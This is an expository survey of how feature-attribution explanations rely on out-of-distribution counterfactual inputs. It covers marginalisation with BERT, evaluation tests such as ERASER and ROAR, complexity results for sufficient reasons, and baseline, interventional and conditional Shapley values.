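# Out-of-distribution counterfactuals in model explanation: marginalisation, nearby sampling, counterfactual training and what is proved about them

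## Why explanations query inputs the model was never trained on

Modern machine learning models, especially neural networks, are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they gave a particular output. Explanation methods try to supply the reason afterwards. Many use feature attribution, which scores each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a patient's age) by its contribution to the prediction. A common way to get the score is to remove the feature and measure how the prediction changes. If a classifier is confident that a film review is negative, and becomes much less confident once the word "dreadful" is removed, then the word presumably mattered.

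A review with words removed, or a photograph with a grey square over the dog's face, is often unlike anything in the training data. Such an input is called out-of-distribution (OOD) because it does not come from the distribution the model was trained on. The model still returns a number for it, and the explanation depends on that number. Researchers disagree about what the number means and have proposed a range of remedies.

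### Removing a feature

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) unifies 26 existing methods under the name removal-based explanation. Three choices define each method: how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure (usually the probability of the predicted class, sometimes the model's error), and how to summarise the results. The summary is necessary because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, usually too many to inspect individually.

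Most models need a value for every feature, so removing one means putting something else in its place. The rule for choosing the replacement is called the replacement function. Let $x_S$ be the values of the features that stay and $\bar S$ the set of features that are removed. The simplest rule sets the removed features to zero, which gives the output $f(x_S, 0)$. Image methods may use grey pixels, blur the region, or fill it in with a generative model. Text methods may delete the word or replace it with a special MASK token. Another rule uses $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the average output over the values that the missing features could take, weighted by their probability given the features that remain. Some rules don't fully remove the feature. Covert and colleagues note that blurring leaves large shapes such as mountains in place, so the output still depends on features that were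 supposed to be removed.

Any rule for removing or replacing features produces a counterfactual input, an altered version of the original. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that every feature-importance explanation relies on such an input, even when its description doesn't mention one. For example, calling a word important means comparing the text with another text that lacks it.

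### Two scores and two kinds of reason

Researchers use the same trick to grade explanations. Suppose a method has picked out a set $S$ of important words, and let $r(x, A)$ be the input with the features in $A$ replaced. With $\hat y$ for the class that the model originally predicted, the two standard scores are

$$\text{Sufficiency} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(r(x, \bar S))_{\hat y}$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(r(x, S))_{\hat y}$$

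Sufficiency is the fall in the probability of the model's answer when only the chosen words are kept, and should be low; comprehensiveness is the fall when those words are removed, and should be high. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.85 on the chosen words alone and 0.30 on everything else, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.60. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text models that give supporting snippets, defined both scores and averaged them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words. At the 5 per cent level, sufficiency depends on the model's output for a text with 95 per cent of its words removed.

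A stricter tradition asks for guarantees. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the current definitions. A set $S$ is a sufficient reason for the prediction $f(x)$ if fixing those features settles the matter whatever the others are:

$$\forall z:\quad f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x)$$

It is a contrastive reason if changing those features, and only those, can change the prediction:

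$$\exists z:\quad f(x_{\bar S};\, z_S) \neq f(x)$$

So $S$ is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive reason. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that lets a machine reject papers. Being over ten pages and in a font below 11 point is a sufficient reason if any such paper is rejected regardless of its content. Another explanation describes a change that would get the paper accepted, such as adding a better motivation and deleting two formulas.

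These definitions need no replacement function because $z$ ranges over every possible value, so a sufficient reason must guarantee the prediction even on nonsensical inputs. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who has an income and either rents or owns a home, and every applicant in the data rents or owns, but not both. Among real applicants, an income alone guarantees approval. Under the formal definition it doesn't, because the model would reject someone with an income who neither rents nor owns, even though the data contains no such person. The sufficient reason for approving a renter with an income must therefore include "rents". *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) describes the same effect in a classifier that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A set of pixels that guarantees "0" among real digits can fail to be a sufficient reason because some completion containing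 part of a cat is classified as "1".

Counterfactual explanations are easy to confuse with the counterfactual inputs described above. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that receives a different prediction, and the user is given it as the explanation, as in "without an income, you would have been refused." A counterfactual input is a query that the method makes while producing an explanation. It may leave the prediction unchanged, and the user may never see it. Amir and colleagues also distinguish contrastive reasons, which name the features to change, from counterfactual explanations, which give the new values.

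### What the model's answer reflects

The best-known objection to out-of-distribution queries comes from Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), who criticised a common test of explanations in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. To check whether a method had found the pixels the model relied on, researchers would blank out the pixels it ranked highest and measure how far accuracy fell. Hooker and colleagues objected that accuracy can fall because information is missing or because the altered image is unlike the training data, and that the test does not separate the two causes.

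In their experiments, a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, correctly classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels evidently still held most of the information a network needs, so lost information can explain at most a small part of the drop.

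Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the network after every removal, though they concede that the retrained network is no longer the one to be explained. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found that retraining can also make a good attribution method look bad. If the test removes the highest-scoring features first, features with strongly negative scores stay in. These often carry a lot of information about the right answer, and the new network learns to use it.

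Hase and colleagues argue that there is no ambiguity, at least for a single trained model, because changing the features changed the output. The output might have been different if the model had been trained on such inputs, but then it would have been a different model. This seems right for a single model. The retraining experiment measures how much information some network could extract from the pixels, whereas an explanation is usually about one particular network.

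Hase and colleagues give another reason to worry about OOD queries, based on what people take an explanation to mean. They borrow an idea from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which studies text classifiers in which one part selects words and another predicts from those words alone. The usual training doesn't prevent the first part from encoding the answer in something like the number of commas it selects, even though a reader assumes that the selected words are the evidence. Hase and colleagues call an explanation socially misaligned when it conveys a different kind of information than people expect.

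They suggest that people expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. People do not expect it to reflect the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples, or the model prior, meaning the network's tendencies that don't come from the data. Training limits these influences to some degree on familiar inputs, but they can affect the model's output much more on OOD inputs, where it had no data to learn from.

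Their example is a classifier that starts from BERT, a general-purpose language model, and learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its prediction for a word, the method replaces the word with the MASK token and compares the outputs. The word is the whole input, so every comparison is with $f(\text{MASK})$, and MASK never appears in the dictionary. Suppose the classifier gives "excellent" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give MASK 0.50. The word's importance is then 0.45. A second classifier, trained from another seed, could learn the dictionary equally well and also give "excellent" 0.95, but happen to give MASK 0.90. The importance would then be 0.05, a ninth as large, although both classifiers learned the same thing about "excellent".

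This case is deliberately extreme. When only one word in a long review is masked, the remaining text is ordinary and constrains the output much more, which is why Hase and colleagues treat misalignment as a matter of degree. Their argument also depends on the claim about what people expect, and they allow that different audiences may interpret the scores differently. An engineer who only wants to know how this network reacts to MASK tokens can learn that from the scores.

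*Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) takes the stricter position that an explanation built from even one OOD input is invalid. That seems too strong, because the damage can vary so much from one query to the next. It can be serious, though. In medical images from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking irrelevant regions pushes predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour is still visible.

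### How hard a question can be

Some of the remedies for OOD queries replace a cheap question with a very expensive one, and computer scientists have a vocabulary for how expensive. It comes down to five terms:

- **P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time that grows only polynomially (as $n^2$ or $n^3$, say) with the size of the input.
- An **NP-complete** problem is one where a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution, but where a fast way of finding solutions would give a fast way for every other problem with that property.
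- **coNP** is the mirror image, the class of problems where one quickly verified counterexample proves that the answer is "no".
- **$\Sigma_2^P$** contains problems that ask whether some choice exists that holds up against every possible reply.
- **#P** contains problems that ask how many solutions there are.

Most researchers believe that no fast algorithm exists for the hardest problems in any of the last four groups, and that the hardest in $\Sigma_2^P$ are harder than anything in NP. Barceló and colleagues showed that simple questions about neural networks with yes/no inputs are among the hardest problems in each group. Deciding whether changing at most $k$ features can flip the prediction is NP-complete. Checking whether a given set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, since a single completion that changes the prediction refutes it. Deciding whether any sufficient reason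 with at most $k$ features exists is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, since some set must preserve the prediction under every completion. Counting the completions that the network accepts is #P-complete. These are worst-case results about networks as a class, and a particular network may be easier.

### Three questions for every remedy

Current remedies include averaging over plausible replacements, sampling close to the original input, and training the model on inputs with features missing. Amir and colleagues class these as heuristics, and wrote in 2024 that the computational complexity of the problem they address "has yet to be thoroughly examined". When judging a remedy, it helps to ask what quantity it is meant to estimate, how hard that quantity is to compute exactly, and how far the practical estimate may be from it.

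Many explanation methods come with no clear statement of what they are meant to measure. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) complains that attribution methods are all said to show which features are important, yet they give very different answers, and their numbers are seldom connected to a question a person might want answered. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and want every study to report its own. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) goes through families of methods and distinguishes the question people use each one to answer from the quantity it estimates.

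Replacing missing features with zeros shows why it matters which quantity a method computes. One run of the model gives $f(x_S, 0)$ exactly, but there is little reason to want that number unless zero means something for the feature. The conditional average $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ has a clear meaning, but with only twenty yes/no features missing, there are more than a million completions, each of which needs a model run and an estimated probability. Practical methods therefore approximate it. Covert and colleagues describe one that conditions only on the pixels bordering the missing patch.

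Counting exactly how many completions a network accepts is #P-complete, but the proportion is easy to estimate by random sampling. In a sample of 10,000 completions, the share accepted will be within about one percentage point of the true proportion about 95% of the time, however many features are missing. Sampling is much less useful for checking a sufficient reason, which guarantees that every completion keeps the prediction. If all 10,000 sampled completions keep it, exceptions are probably rare, but a single exception among the trillions not drawn would still break the guarantee.

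A fast heuristic may leave all three questions unanswered. For example, a researcher might average the model's outputs over ten replacements from any available generator, without establishing which distribution the replacements should come from, how much computation the exact average would take, or how far an average of ten draws can be from it. The heuristic may still do better than a MASK token in experiments, but that comparison doesn't bound the error of either method.

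## Input marginalisation: averaging over plausible replacement words

Input marginalisation is the best-known way of averaging over replacements for text. The researcher removes a word, tries many words that could plausibly fill its place instead of a MASK token, runs the classifier on each version, and averages the outputs, giving likelier words more weight. This estimates the conditional average $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. If the output on the real sentence is much higher than the average, the removed word mattered.

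### From pixels to words

The idea came to text from work on images. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) built on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, who had considered three ways to find out what a classifier would predict without a feature. The first is to label the value as unknown, which few classifiers allow. The second is to retrain the classifier without the feature, which is impractical for a large network. The third is to average the classifier's predictions over the values the feature could take.

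The 2008 method drew those values from the feature's overall distribution and ignored the rest of the input. This is crude for images, where a pixel in the middle of a blue sky is almost certainly blue. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore slid a 10-by-10-pixel window across the image and drew ten replacements for each window from a normal distribution conditioned on the pixels just around it. Processing one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

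They noticed that a pixel now gets a high score only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its neighbours. They counted this as an improvement, because a predictable pixel is redundant. The same property later became the main objection to marginalisation for text.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the normal distribution with a neural network that fills in missing parts of photographs. They searched for a small region that preserves the classification when the network fills in everything else, which took about a minute per image. They describe this as marginalising, though for one of their generators a single average filling worked better than random samples. Amir and colleagues instead classify the method as proximity sampling, which queries inputs close to the original. Both labels are defensible,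 since a photograph with one region filled in is still close to the original, but Chang and colleagues set out to estimate the conditional average.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, brought the method to text. Their worry was that classifiers tend to be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs. Blanking out any word at all may then lower the prediction, which makes unimportant words look important. Text also has a practical advantage over images. BERT learned language by guessing masked words, so it directly supplies a probability for every token that could fill a gap. (Tokens are the units BERT reads: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It has 30,522 of them.)

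### How the method scores a word

Let $x_{-i}$ be the sentence without its $i$-th word, and let $f$ be the classifier's probability for the class under explanation. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Mask the word and run BERT, which gives a probability $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ for every token $w$.
2. Keep only the set $C$ of candidates whose probability is above 0.00001.
3. Put each candidate in the gap and run the classifier on the resulting sentence.
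4. Average the outputs, weighted by BERT's probabilities:

$$m_i = \frac{\sum_{w \in C} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{-i}, w)}{\sum_{w \in C} p(w \mid x_{-i})}$$

5. Compare the average with the original output in log-odds:

$$a_i = \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{1 - f(x)} - \log_2 \frac{m_i}{1 - m_i}$$

A score of 1 means the odds of the class halve when the word is unknown. A negative score means the word lowered the odds of the class.

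The cut-off in step 2 avoids most of the computation. It leaves an average of 791 candidates per position, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the whole vocabulary. A cut-off of 0.0001 leaves an average of 171 candidates and still gives a correlation of 0.9988. That is better than always taking the 1,000 most likely tokens (0.9958), presumably because the number of plausible replacements varies widely between positions.

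Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gives it a 0.979 probability of being positive. The second comma gives no information about the film, yet replacing it with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. The log-odds fall from 5.54 to 3.02, so the comma gets a score of about 2.5.

With marginalisation, one candidate for the gap is "a", which has a BERT probability of 0.009 and leaves the prediction at 0.977. Another is "not", which has a probability of 0.002 and lowers the prediction to 0.457. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the remaining 0.989 of the probability belongs to the comma itself and to other tokens that leave the prediction at 0.979. Then

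$$m = 0.989 \times 0.979 + 0.009 \times 0.977 + 0.002 \times 0.457 \approx 0.978$$

and the comma's score is about 0.07. The word "not" would change the prediction a great deal, but BERT considers it so unlikely here that it lowers the average by only 0.001.

The method compares each word with its likely replacements, so it can detect effects that blanking misses. In a negative review where "bit" softens "disappointing", marginalisation gives "bit" a negative score, since a likely replacement such as "very" would have made the review harsher. Replacing "bit" with a blank did not reveal this softening effect.

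The scores also depend on the probabilities the language model assigns to replacement words. Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and explained the same classifier again. In their example, the score of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321, and that of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007. They take this as a sign that better language models give better explanations, but the scores from the two versions of BERT could equally be measuring different things. The word "film" is much easier to predict if the text is known to be a film review, and the method doesn't specify whether the replacement probabilities should reflect that knowledge.

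### The first tests

To compare methods, Kim and colleagues used each method's scores to rank the words in 700 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They then replaced the words from the top down with words sampled from BERT, until they had replaced 20% of each sentence. If the ranking is good, the classifier's probability should fall quickly, so the area under the probability curve (AUC) should be small. Marginalisation had an AUC of 0.4972, against 0.5284 for scoring words by replacing them with the padding token and 0.5170 for scoring them with the unknown-word token.

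The collection also includes human sentiment labels for single words, which allowed two more tests. In 100 sentences, the ten highest-scoring words included 72% of the words people had labelled positive, against 64% for padding. In 500 explanations, words labelled neutral had an average score of 0.053, against 0.175 for padding.

These results are weaker than they look. The sentences average about 20 tokens, so ten words chosen at random would already include about half of the positive ones. Also, many neutral words are grammatical words that BERT can easily guess, and marginalisation gives such words low scores whether or not the classifier relies on them.

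### A ranking that reverses with the test

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, repeated the comparison with six tests and three datasets. Besides the film reviews, they used e-SNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and MultiRC, which asks questions about passages of about 300 tokens. They added the simplest baseline, deleting the word and closing the gap, which Kim and colleagues had left out.

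They reproduced the original result. Then they ran the same test again, but deleted the top-ranked words instead of replacing them with BERT's suggestions. The order of the methods reversed (lower is better):

| How the explanation removes a word | SST-2, test deletes words | SST-2, test uses BERT words | e-SNLI, test deletes words | e-SNLI, test uses BERT words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalisation | 0.4732 | 0.4922 | 0.3912 | 0.2816 |
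| Plain deletion | 0.4241 | 0.5065 | 0.2506 | 0.3328 |
| Padding token | 0.4374 | 0.4970 | 0.2798 | 0.3240 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.4464 | 0.5047 | 0.3742 | 0.3636 |

Marginalisation ranks best of the four methods when the test replaces words using BERT and worst when the test deletes them. The ranking also reversed on SST-2 when the replacement words came from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

Plain deletion wins the deletion test because it scores each word by how much the prediction falls when that word is deleted, and the test begins by deleting the word with the highest score. No other ranking can produce a larger fall at that first step. The first step strongly affects the result because the whole test deletes only four words from a 20-token sentence.

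Marginalisation probably does better in the other test for a similar reason. In that test, Pham and colleagues replace each word with BERT's top suggestion, which is the original word 49% of the time in the film reviews. Those replacements leave the text unchanged. Marginalisation gives predictable words low scores, so they are rarely among the first words replaced.

Pham and colleagues argue that the same bias affects other tests based on removing words, including sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Chang and colleagues had already conceded, similarly, that their best method for images might be better adapted to a test that fills in pixels with the same generator. But their methods that used other context-based fillings also beat blurring and random colours in that test, so an exact match between method and test can't fully explain the results.

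This is still a problem. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, cite evidence that such tests favour explanations that use the same replacement function as the test, and decided not to use them. They instead examined how three sound classifiers react to replacements in 1,100 recordings. Neither zeros nor random noise was a neutral replacement. When they replaced a whole recording with zeros, the top prediction was "Silence" for two of the classifiers and "Music" for the third. Random noise usually produced "White noise" or "Static".

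They then replaced only parts of each recording and followed the outputs for all 527 sound classes. Between 41% and 77% of the movement in the outputs was at right angles to the straight line between those for the fully replaced recording and those for the original. A score for a single class cannot measure this sideways movement. If a partly replaced recording were just a weaker version of the original, its outputs would lie on the line. The experiment doesn't test marginalisation itself, because none of the replacements came from a model of plausible sounds. But it does show why agreement between an explanation and a test that uses the same replacement function is weak evidence.

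Two of the tests Pham and colleagues ran don't remove any words. One compares explanations with words that people highlighted as important. Plain deletion did better overall on all three datasets. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was slightly higher on film reviews (0.534 against 0.519) and much higher on MultiRC (0.232 against 0.093). However, people had marked whole sentences in MultiRC, which lowers the score of any method that picks out only a few words. Human highlights are also an imperfect standard, because a classifier may rely on words that people would ignore.

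The other test randomises the classifier's final layer, which should change an explanation of the classifier a lot. On the film reviews, 71% of the plain-deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of the marginalisation scores. Some marginalisation scores stayed close to zero no matter how many times Pham and colleagues randomised the layer.

### Why predictable words score near zero

One of those scores belonged to "stepping", in a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher". BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979 in that position, followed by "rolling" at 0.005 and "casting" at 0.002. The original word is thus by far the likeliest candidate, and putting it back changes nothing. If $q$ is the probability of the original word and $r$ is the average output over all the other candidates, then

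$$m = q\, f(x) + (1 - q)\, r$$

$$f(x) - m = (1 - q)\,(f(x) - r) \le 1 - q$$

For "stepping", the original output and the average can differ by at most 0.021 for any classifier. Pham and colleagues found that BERT gives its top guess an average probability of at least 0.81 when that guess is right, so the typical limit for such words is about 0.19.

This limit applies to differences in probability. Kim and colleagues use log-odds, which are less restrictive. If the classifier's original output is 0.9, "stepping" can score at most 0.28, even if every other word would lower the output to zero. If the original output is 0.999, the same case gives a score of 4.5, because a fall from 0.999 to 0.978 is a large change in odds. So a predictable word can get a high score, but only when the classifier is extremely confident and nearly every alternative would overturn its prediction.

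Pham and colleagues consider this a flaw, since a classifier may rely heavily on a word that BERT finds easy to guess. Zintgraf and colleagues saw the same behaviour as an advantage when explaining image classifiers. They disagree because they want the score to measure different things. Marginalisation measures how much the prediction depends on information that only this word supplies, and "stepping" supplies almost none to a reader who has seen "a good ... stone for". Finding out which words the classifier uses requires a different measure.

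The difference is most serious when several words predict each other. In an e-SNLI example, one sentence says that people are preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, and the other that they are preparing cars for racing. The phrase "hot air balloons" makes the two sentences contradict each other. But BERT can guess "hot", "air" and "balloons" from the rest of the text with probabilities of 0.9997, 0.988 and 0.963, so each word gets a score near zero and the explanation misses the phrase.

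Leaving the original word out of the average would not solve this. The alternatives to "stepping" have a combined probability of about 0.02, so the method would again be averaging over implausible sentences, which it was meant to avoid. Pham and colleagues suggest that marginalisation may work better for whole phrases.

They also question whether single words need such a remedy. Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on e-SNLI and 1.1 on MultiRC. Replacing the word using BERT lowered it by 2.2, 4.9 and 0.2 points. These small drops offer only limited reassurance, because accuracy changes only when the predicted label does. Blanking the comma in "clearly, great fun" did not change the label but still produced a score of 2.5. Deletion does far more damage when many words are missing. LIME removes about half the words at a time,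 and using BERT replacements improved its results in tests that retrain the classifier. However, marginalisation did poorly when Hase and colleagues compared five replacement functions.

### Removing words and retraining

The retraining tests follow remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a method proposed by Hooker and colleagues. Pham and colleagues scored every word in the training and test sentences, deleted the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% from each sentence, and trained five new classifiers on what was left. If the explanations had found the useful words, the new classifiers should do badly. A second version used BERT to replace the words instead of deleting them.

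Marginalisation and plain deletion both evidently find words that matter, but plain deletion did slightly better. Accuracy was 92.6% with no words deleted and 89.2% with a random 10% deleted. Deleting the 10% that marginalisation ranked highest lowered it to 76.22%, and deleting the 10% that plain deletion ranked highest lowered it to 74.59% ($p = 0.037$).

The difference between them is less certain. This was one of six comparisons, and the other five had $p$-values between 0.17 and 0.92. Marginalisation did slightly better in two of those. Even if the methods were equally good, six independent comparisons would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one $p$-value below 0.05. The results therefore support Pham and colleagues' main claim, that they found no evidence that marginalisation is better than plain deletion, but don't establish that it is worse.

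Retraining replaces the network under study and leaves strongly negative features in the input. The pattern of deletions can also reveal the label. Suppose an explanation method always picked the first word of positive reviews and the last word of negative ones. A new classifier could learn the label from which end of the review was missing a word, so its high accuracy would be little evidence of what the deleted words contributed. García-Peguinho and colleagues cite evidence that image models can infer the class from the shape of the removed region.

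*F-Fidelity* (2024) deals with this leak by fine-tuning the model on inputs with randomly chosen features removed, so the explanation being tested does not influence the training. The model being tested is still an altered one, but the same altered model is used for every explanation method.

### What is known about the error

Computing the exact average over BERT's distribution is practical for a single word, since it takes at most 30,522 runs of the classifier. Kim and colleagues give no error bound for their shortcut, but a simple one follows because $f$ lies between 0 and 1. If the discarded candidates have a total probability of $\varepsilon$, the shortcut changes the average by at most $\varepsilon$. With a cut-off of 0.00001, $\varepsilon$ could in principle be as high as 0.31, because so many tokens can be discarded. The correlation of 0.9999 suggests that it is normally tiny.

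Pham and colleagues used only BERT's ten most likely words, which cover 81% of the probability on film reviews and so give a bound of 0.19. Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.72 with those of the original method, although both versions performed similarly in the deletion tests. Log-odds also magnify small errors when the average is close to 0 or 1.

A similar bound covers errors in BERT. If $\delta$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that BERT and the true distribution assign to any set of words, the average is off by at most $\delta$. This bound is of little practical use because nobody knows the true probabilities for a particular gap in a particular sentence. The effect of extra training on the scores of "film" and "movie" suggests that the error can matter.

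Exact computation soon becomes impractical when several words are missing, because the number of combinations is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the number of missing words. Two missing words have about 930 million combinations. Keeping only ten candidates for each of ten missing words leaves $10^{10}$ queries, which would take nearly four months at a thousand queries per second. There is probably no general shortcut, because with equally likely yes/no features the average is the share of completions that the network accepts, and counting those is #P-complete.

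Random sampling avoids this cost, as it does when estimating that share. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of $n$ independent samples is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

of the exact average with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With the ten samples that Zintgraf and colleagues used, the bound at 95% confidence is as loose as 0.43, although they saw no significant difference when they took more.

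But sampling several words requires a joint distribution over them, and BERT directly provides only a separate set of probabilities for each masked position. For two missing words, Kim and colleagues fill one gap first, then use BERT to predict the other word given the first, and multiply the two probabilities. Starting with the other gap may give a different result. Suppose BERT gives "brown" a probability of 0.5 when both words of "brown cats" are masked, and then gives "cats" 0.4 once "brown" is in place. The pair has a probability of 0.20. In the other order, BERT might give "cats" 0.3 and then "brown" 0.5, so the same pair would have a probability of 0.15.

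The two orders need not agree. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain this by counting. Suppose a language has two words and every text is two words long. Three numbers determine a joint distribution over the four possible texts, since the four probabilities add up to 1. A masked language model gives four numbers even if it only predicts one missing word at a time, because each position has a separate probability for each possible word in the other position. If those four numbers are chosen freely, usually no joint distribution matches them all, and the mismatch grows rapidly with longer texts and larger vocabularies.

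To measure the inconsistency, Young and colleagues used sets of eight probabilities in which any seven determine the eighth if a joint distribution exists. They tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT, on 7,431 such sets. The calculated probability typically differed from the model's own by a factor of more than two. In *CONTESTS*, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024) compared the two orders of filling in adjacent words. All seven masked language models they tested showed statistically significant inconsistencies, on both Wikipedia articles and recent news. The median difference was close to zero, but differences varied widely between word pairs. They were smaller for larger models.

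*Path-Dependent Denoising* (Kim, 2026) studies language models that generate text by filling in masked words in any order. It proves that all orders agree if the model has learned the true probabilities for every possible set of masked words, but finds no reason to expect exact agreement from real networks. *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* (Taguchi, 2026) points out that any single fixed order defines a proper probability distribution. A researcher who keeps to one order will therefore get a well-defined average, but the score will depend partly on which order they chose.

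The size of this effect can be measured. *Path-Dependent Denoising* shows that sampling words in one order and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between the two orders' probabilities gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. By Pinsker's inequality, the averages from the two orders can differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A small $D$ would show that the order hardly matters for that sentence, though the distributions from both orders could still be far from the true distribution of words.

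## Shapley values: two ways to average over missing features

Averaging over one missing word at a time overlooks phrases such as "hot air balloons", because the remaining words reveal the missing one. Shapley values reduce this problem by measuring what a feature adds to every possible subset of the other features. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee popularised them in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

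Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let the value function $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. So if someone reveals the features one at a time in a random order, $\phi_i$ is the average change in $v$ when feature $i$ appears.

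*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) lists the four axioms that justify the formula. The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Two features that always contribute equally get equal scores. A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero. If one value function is a weighted sum of others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies all four. But the axioms don't specify how to compute $v$ from a model that needs a value for every feature.

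### Three ways to fill in the missing features

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, study three value functions:

$$\text{Baseline:}\quad v_b(S) = f(x_S;\, z^{\text{ref}}_{\bar S})$$

$$\text{Interventional:}\quad v_i(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

$$\text{Conditional:}\quad v_c(S) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

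Baseline Shapley values fill in the missing features from one fixed reference input, such as all zeros. Interventional values fill them in from inputs drawn at random from the data, regardless of the known features. Conditional values use only inputs that match the known features. Interventional and conditional values are the same if the features are independent. Some authors call interventional values "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold".

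An interventional query copies all missing features from the same random input, so they fit each other but may not fit the known features. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a person who has never married can receive the relationship status "husband" from someone else. Conditional values avoid such combinations. Input marginalisation uses the same conditional average, but computes only the term of the Shapley sum in which $i$ is the only missing feature.

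### Two features that always agree

A small example shows the drawback of each choice. Suppose a dataset has two yes/no features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are always equal, so half of the inputs are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$. A model outputs 0 for $(0,0)$ and 1 for $(1,1)$, and we want to explain its output for $(1,1)$. The model could be using $x_1$, $x_2$, or both, and we can't tell which from the data.

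The average output is $v(\emptyset) = 1/2$ when neither feature is known and 1 when both are. Under the conditional value function, knowing that either feature is 1 also determines the other, so $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 1$. Each feature therefore adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so both Shapley values are 1/4.

The interventional calculation also needs the outputs for two inputs that never occur. Let $a = f(1,0)$ and $b = f(0,1)$. If only $x_1$ is known, the missing $x_2$ is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, so $v(\{1\}) = (1+a)/2$. In the same way, $v(\{2\}) = (1+b)/2$. Then

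$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\tfrac{1+a}{2} - \tfrac12\right] + \tfrac12\left[1 - \tfrac{1+b}{2}\right] = \tfrac14 + \tfrac{a-b}{4}$$

and $\phi_2 = \tfrac14 - \tfrac{a-b}{4}$. Four yes/no models fit the data:

| Model | $f(1,0)$ | $f(0,1)$ | Conditional values | Interventional values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 0) |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (0, 1/2) |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
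| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |

Conditional values can't distinguish these four models, and neither can any other method that queries only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, because all four models have the same outputs there. Interventional values show whether the model uses only $x_1$ or only $x_2$, but they can't distinguish "and" from "or". The information about which feature the model uses comes entirely from $a - b$, the difference between two out-of-distribution outputs. Baseline values with $(0,0)$ as the reference depend on the same two outputs, since $\phi_1 = (1 + a - b)/2$.

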